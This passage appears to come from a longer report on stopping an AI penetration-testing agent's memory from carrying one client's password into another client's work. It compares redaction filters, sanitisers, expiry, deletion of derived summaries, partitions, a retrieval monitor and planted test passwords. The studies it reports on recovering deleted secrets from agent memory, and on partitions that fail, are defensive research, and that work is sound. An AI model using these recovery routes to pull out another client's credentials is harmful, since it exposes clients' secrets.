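A redaction filter looks for secrets in each note and blanks them out before saving. OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes guidance on software security, offers a free one that screens everything an agent reads from or writes to its memory. Help Net Security's *OWASP Agent Memory Guard* reports that, in a benchmark, the program caught 37 of 40 harmful entries and flagged none of the 15 harmless ones.

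Two of the three misses were access tokens, which are passwords for software. The filter required exactly 36 characters after the prefix of a GitHub token, and this one had 37. It required 35 for a Google key, and this one had 38. The program's creator, Vaishnavi Gudur, chose fixed lengths to avoid flagging random strings and planned looser patterns for a later version. Version 0.3.1 came out in August 2026, so the filter may now catch both.

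The benchmark is too small to show that false alarms are rare. It has only 15 harmless entries, and a filter that wrongly flagged one harmless entry in ten would still flag none of them about a fifth of the time. In addition, most of the harmful entries were attacks on the agent, not passwords it had noted down while working.

The firm could catch some passwords that fit no standard pattern by matching exact text. The software that carries out a login has the password, so it could remove that exact string from every later note. This would catch passwords the agent had used, but not ones it had only seen, and it would miss a password the agent wrote with a space in the middle.

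### Stripping out the details of one task

A broader approach is to save only what another task could use. Chen, Zhang and colleagues, in *Deployment-Time Memorization in Foundation-Model Agents*, planted random codes in chat histories and then tried to get a model to reveal them. The attempts recovered 73% of the codes with one model and 70% with another when the store held the users' full messages, but 29% and 28% when it held only key facts about each user. With only key facts stored, the models' accuracy on ordinary questions about the user fell by about five percentage points.

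A summariser can easily drop a random code because it is unrelated to the rest of the chat. A security agent's summariser may be more likely to keep a working password, which is relevant to the agent's work. *AgentLeak* (2026) reports that a prototype filter that sanitises messages and shared memory in multi-agent systems reduced leaks through these channels from 31.5% to 2.4%, with a moderate drop of 4.7 points in task success.

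Yang and colleagues, who studied how one user's conventions affect another user's answers, tested a sanitiser on the same hospital and Slack tasks. Before the agent saves an interaction, a language model rewrites it to keep the request, the facts and the steps of the solution, and to remove personal preferences, special definitions and local ways of working. If the model can't separate the two, the agent saves nothing. The table shows how often a stored convention changed another user's result without and with the sanitiser.

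| Setting | Meaning of a term | Handling of data | Way of working | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slack workspace | 83% → 0% | 20% → 7% | 67% → 7% | 57% → 6% |
| Hospital database eICU | 89% → 63% | 67% → 7% | 64% → 50% | 71% → 33% |
| Hospital database MIMIC-III | 59% → 28% | 69% → 47% | 44% → 41% | 60% → 41% |

The sanitiser nearly solved the problem on Slack, where the shared memory consisted of conversation. In the hospital databases, each entry also contained the code used to answer the earlier question. For example, the sanitiser removed the sentence asking for rounded costs but left the command that rounded them, and the agent copied it. Copying was more common with MIMIC-III, probably because its many linked tables make queries harder to write from scratch.

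A check on the code itself could remove a rounding command, since the command sits in one place. A way of working is harder to remove because it shapes the whole program, including the order of the steps.

A password written into one of the firm's saved programs is like the rounding command. A code-scanning tool could find the password and replace it with a variable. Client A's request to skip servers with "test" in their names might instead be spread over several steps, and a program could keep following it after every mention of Client A was removed.

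### Expiry dates

An expiry date makes the second premise false even if nobody remembers the entry. The natural date for Client A's password is March 31, when the permission ends. A rule based only on age, such as Claude Code's 30-day limit for transcripts, can keep the password past that date. A rule based on recent use could be worse. Lin and colleagues warn that such rules can keep harmful entries while discarding legitimate ones. If a search returned the password during Client B's test, that would count as a use and postpone its deletion.

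Expiry causes a problem if Client A returns in June and asks the firm to check its repairs, because the agent no longer has the March report. The firm could keep the report in an archive that the agent cannot search, then load it for the new engagement.

### What a deletion leaves behind

Deleting a log does not delete a summary, saved skill or copied file made from it, because software usually deletes an item by its identifier and many stores keep no link between the items. Saleh, Nahavandi and colleagues (2026), in *AfterDeleteBench*, measured the effect as follows:

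1. They put an invented secret code in an agent's memory, along with some background facts.
2. Software built a summary by joining the text of the records.
3. They deleted the record with the code and confirmed that it was gone.
4. They asked the model for the code.
5. They repeated the test with a matched memory that had never contained the code.

Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model, gave the exact code in 68% of 200 cases, and in 64% of another 200 with different kinds of codes and wording. It never did so when the memory hadn't contained the code, or when the system kept only the original records and no summary.

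The summary repeated its sources word for word, so the code was certain to survive. Chen and colleagues ran a similar test with model-written summaries, which often left the code out. After they deleted the original message, they could still recover the code in about 20% of cases. A firm whose agent writes detailed summaries might expect an outcome between these two results.

An agent can also piece together a secret that no single entry contains. In another experiment, Saleh and colleagues stored the three parts of a code in separate entries, along with a rule for combining them, and three models reconstructed the code in 62% to 99% of cases. Similarly, deleting the note with Client A's full login would do little to protect the login if other notes held the address, the account name and the password.

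Deleting the derived copies solved the problem in both studies. Saleh and colleagues removed every summary that drew on the deleted record and rebuilt it from the remaining records, and the models then recovered nothing. Chen and colleagues got the same result whether they rewrote the summary, dropped it or replaced the code with a redaction mark. Both teams knew where the copies were, but a firm would know this only if its software had recorded the sources of every summary from the start.

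The agent can also undo a deletion. When Saleh and colleagues let software save a code that Qwen had just recovered, Qwen gave the code in all 76 new sessions, up from 64 of 76. The other two models showed little or no consistent increase. A filter that blocked the exact code from being saved again prevented the increase but did not affect the copies already in memory.

### The price of complete deletion

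*Forget the Lineage* (Ameur, Mokhtari and Bouzefrane, 2026) treats everything the model could see when it wrote an entry as a source of that entry, since any of it might have influenced the result. The paper's system, LinEra, encrypts each entry with a key that depends on the keys of all its sources. Destroying one source's key makes everything derived from that source unreadable, including copies in old backups.

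LinEra was tested against an attacker who has every file and the current keys. After ordinary deletion, the attacker could recover 70 of 71 secrets. Giving each entry its own independent key reduced this only to 67, because the derived entries stayed readable. With LinEra, the attacker recovered none.

But the method also erases entries that merely had the deleted text as a source and may contain nothing from it. If the firm deletes a random share *p* of its messages, an entry written from *f* messages survives with a probability of about

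$$(1-p)^f$$

With *p* = 1%, an entry written from four messages has a 96% chance of surviving, and one written from 150 messages has a 22% chance. In the experiment, deleting 1% of messages erased 3.8% of the entries when the model wrote from four messages at a time, and 73.0% when it summarised whole sessions and could see earlier summaries. Lin and colleagues report that the score for answering questions from the surviving memories then fell from 27.8 to 13.8 with session summaries, but only from 31.8 to 30.7 with four-message entries. Rewriting the lost entries from the remaining messages restored most of the benefit but required extra calls to the model.

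This gives the firm a reason to summarise each client's work separately. If one summary covered both Client A and Client B, deleting Client A's messages would destroy the summary for Client B too.

Some systems fall well short of this standard. Ameur and colleagues found that the version of Mem0 they used writes a memory's old text into a history table when it deletes the memory. *FORGETMENOT* (2026), an audit of five commercial agents, reports that deleting all memories greatly reduced leaks, but every agent still leaked something. Restoring a backup can also bring back a deleted password unless the software reapplies deletions made since the backup.

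Related information can reveal a deleted fact even when no copy survives. Wang and Zhang (2026), in *MemLeak*, deleted facts about invented people and found that models could work out 18.3% of them from other text about the same person and 12.0% from the person's remaining pictures. Removing related pictures too cut the rate from pictures to 2.0%, but also deleted 21% of the pictures the user wanted to keep. Nobody could work out a random password this way, but screenshots of Client A's backup software might reveal which weakness the firm had found.

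### Partitions by engagement

A partition makes the third premise false by limiting which entries a search can rank. The firm needs a separate partition for each engagement, because its testers, its repository and even its clients can each be involved in more than one engagement.

Mudgal, Zhao and colleagues (2026) also used the name MemLeak, for a study of what happens when many users share one memory. According to Lin and colleagues, an ordinary search of the shared memory returned other users' entries. Each of three controls prevented this: dividing the store, filtering the search by owner, and checking the owner of each result before passing it to the model. The study used invented users. The controls also depend on correct ownership labels. If someone files Client A's note under Client B, all three controls would let it through, even when used together.

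Software can also fail to fully enforce a partition. *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* describes tests of a service that divides agents into groups. About 44% of searches from the wrong group returned the protected entry, and one in seven searches from the right group missed it. An agent that had an entry's identifier could also read it directly from another group, because the software checked only which customer the agent belonged to when handling direct reads. The developers later fixed this, and direct reads were then blocked in all 36 forbidden cases and allowed in all 36 permitted ones.

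A weaker kind of partition sorts memories under headings but still shows them all to the model. *Mitigating Unintended Memory Use in LLMs via Structured Memory* tests this on *PersistBench*. Fixed headings reduced leaks of information between parts of a user's life in six of seven models, and headings adapted to the memories reduced them in all seven.

### Checking permission before the search

When one store holds entries with different permissions, the order in which the software ranks entries and checks permission can change what it returns. In the earlier example with three notes, Client A's note scored 0.89 against Client B's task and the note on Client B's web login scored 0.73. Suppose the software returns at most one note. If it ranks first and checks permission afterwards, it picks Client A's note, rejects it and returns nothing. If it checks permission first, it returns the note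 on Client B's web login.

Liu recommends the second order where the store allows it, so that permitted entries fill the available space. He also argues that checking the agent's answer is too late, because by then the model has read the forbidden entry. A security agent, for example, could attempt a login before it writes any answer.

Liu's rule depends on who was present when the agent recorded an entry. In all 79 of his test scenarios, it supplied the permitted entries and blocked the forbidden ones. The software also fell back to public entries in all 16 scenarios where it was meant to. These results confirm that the software followed the rule, but not how often real records would contain the information the rule needs.

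Summaries are harder to handle because, in one of the three stores Liu examined, a summary could combine facts from several conversations without recording which conversation each fact came from. The software could not check the facts one by one, so it withheld the whole summary from everyone except the agent's owner. Liu accepts that this rule will sometimes withhold too much. For the firm, a mixed summary would be unavailable in April even if most of it concerned Client B.

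### A monitor for retrieved entries

When labels are missing, software can try to judge from the text whether a retrieved entry belongs. Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues (2026) built a monitor of this kind in *Remembering More, Risking More*, the study that gave office assistants the same 40 requests as their memory grew. The monitor runs after the search but before the model answers. It lists the names and attributes in the request and in each retrieved entry, compares them, and adds details such as similarity scores and the age of the entries. It then predicts whether the answer will contain a violation.

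The monitor caught 97.0% of violations in the medical practice and 98.4% in the registrar's office. This share is its recall. Its F1 score, which combines recall with precision (the share of alarms that are correct), was 0.692 and 0.573. The precision *P* follows from the recall *R* and the F1 score:

$$P = \frac{F_1 \times R}{2R - F_1}$$

This gives about 0.54 for the medical practice, where roughly 46 of every 100 alarms were false, and about 0.40 for the registrar's office, where roughly 60 of every 100 were. These figures are approximations because the published scores are averages over eight memory designs.

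The proportion of alarms that are false would probably be higher in ordinary work, because the researchers chose requests that tend to cause violations. If a quarter of the medical cases were violations, the figures would imply that the monitor flagged about 28% of the harmless cases. At the same rates, if only 20 of 1,000 ordinary requests led to a violation, the monitor would catch about 19 and raise about 270 false alarms.

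The harm from a false alarm depends on how the software responds. Al-Tawaha and colleagues suggest dropping the suspicious entries, answering without memory, or sending the request for verification. If the software drops entries or ignores memory, a false alarm on Tuesday could leave the agent without the password it needs for Client A. If it sends requests for verification, a tester would have to review hundreds of harmless cases and might start approving them without reading closely.

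The monitor was also trained on labels from an automated judge that often wrongly identified memory as the cause of a problem, so some of the monitor's errors may come from the judge. The monitor suits a store full of old, unlabelled notes better than a new one where the firm can record the engagement from the start.

### Client A's password in April

Suppose the firm combines the simpler controls. In March, the software opens a partition for Client A's engagement and labels every entry with the engagement and its end date. When the agent finds the password, the software moves it to the vault. On Tuesday, the agent retrieves Monday's note, requests entry A-17 from the vault and continues its work.

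On March 31 the vault stops releasing the password, and the partition can no longer be searched. The firm then deletes the partition with its summaries and skills, and stores the report for Client A elsewhere. Client B's test starts with an empty partition, so a search for "backup server" finds nothing from March.

The most likely gap is a copy outside the partition, such as a transcript or a script in the firm's shared repository, which an agent with file access might find. The firm would need to run each engagement in its own folder or on its own machine, with no access to the others. It could also block connections to any address outside Client B's scope. The agent then couldn't enter Client A's server even with a working password, but it could still try that password on Client B's server. Owner labels like those that So and colleagues tested would probably reduce that risk.

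### When two engagements share a server

Full separation works less well if the engagements overlap. Suppose the same company runs backups for Client A and Client B on one management server. The company has given the firm a test account on that server, and both contracts allow the firm to use it. In March, the agent finds a fault in the server's settings that exposes every customer's backups.

With separate stores, the agent has to find the fault again in April. If it doesn't, Client B will get a report that omits a fault the firm already knew about. But the firm found it during confidential work for Client A, so the contracts determine whether it can tell Client B. A person has to settle this before the software can apply the answer.

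Labels on individual entries can handle part of the problem. Let *E*(*m*) be the set of engagements that may use entry *m*. The test account could have the set {A, B}, while Client A's own password would have {A}. An entry *d* that a model writes from several others should be open only to engagements that may use all of them:

$$E(d) = E(m_1) \cap E(m_2) \cap \dots \cap E(m_n)$$

This follows the logic of Liu's rule, but it rules out the lessons a firm most wants to share. If the agent draws a general lesson from work for Client A and a third client, Client C, the intersection of {A} and {C} is empty and no engagement may use the lesson. A person must decide to open the lesson to other engagements. Liu does not let software make that decision, because software would have to infer who may know what, and could infer wrongly.

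Reviewers who check entries one at a time can also miss sensitive information that emerges only when entries are combined. *Can Agents Keep Secrets They Were Never Told?* (2026) describes 288 invented cases in which no single session contains the sensitive fact, but several sessions together reveal it. One lesson might mention that a backup company uses a weak default setting, and another that a retail client uses that company. Neither names Client A, but a tester who knows that Client A is the firm's only retail client could connect them. The shared playbook in *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* poses a similar risk, since a researcher's choice of methods can hint at unpublished work.

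### A fresh store or reviewed lessons

The firm can start each engagement with an empty store or with a small library of general lessons that a person has approved. In both cases, the agent keeps its own notes during the engagement.

| | Fresh store only | Fresh store and reviewed lessons |
|---|---|---|
| What Client B's session can retrieve | Notes from Client B's test | The same, and approved lessons from all clients |
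| What the firm loses | Everything learned in earlier work, apart from what its staff remember | Details that the reviewer removes |
| Extra work | Little, once each engagement has its own store | A review of each lesson, including any code |
| Likely failure | The agent repeats old mistakes | The reviewer misses a client's detail |

Starting with an empty store is safer than deleting memories from an existing one. *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* (2026) treats a model that starts clean each time as the best possible case in its deletion experiments, since there is nothing to delete. Strong models may also lose little performance by starting fresh. Claude Opus 4.8 solved Lovelace and colleagues' practice machines without memory of earlier trials, though experience might help more on longer jobs.

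The evidence for general lessons is encouraging but comes from other kinds of work. General lessons carried over to a new task better than full records in Hu and colleagues' games, and leaving out the original values did little harm in *Agent Workflow Memory*. So what the firm shares will probably be almost as useful without hosts and passwords.

A reviewed library makes sense if the firm does many similar tests and somebody has time to check each lesson. The agent should be able to read the library but not write to it. A model could draft a lesson such as "check early whether backup software stores passwords in plain text", and a tester who knows both the engagement and the contract could approve it. Written advice is easier to review than saved programs. Yang and colleagues' results show how much can remain in code after the text around it is clean. A firm that doesn't have time for review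 is better off with fresh stores alone.

### Checking the controls with a planted password

The firm can test any of these arrangements by planting a unique, fake password in a practice engagement and looking for it in later ones. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) recommends regularly planting such strings in one customer's data and scanning for them in the output produced for other customers. Scanning only the output would miss a password that the agent retrieved but didn't mention, so the firm should also search the context window and the requests the agent sends.

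*Who Remembers What?* adds earlier checks. Its test hides private facts in ordinary-looking files and records whether the agent opens them. It then looks for those facts in the record passed to the model that writes the memories, in the user's own store, and in other users' stores. For the firm, this would show whether a password escaped because the agent wrote it down or because the partition failed.

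The search should cover the raw text. In one of Saleh and colleagues' tests, two models had an official score of zero because their answers were in the wrong format, but the deleted code appeared in 77 of 104 replies from one and 78 of 104 from the other.
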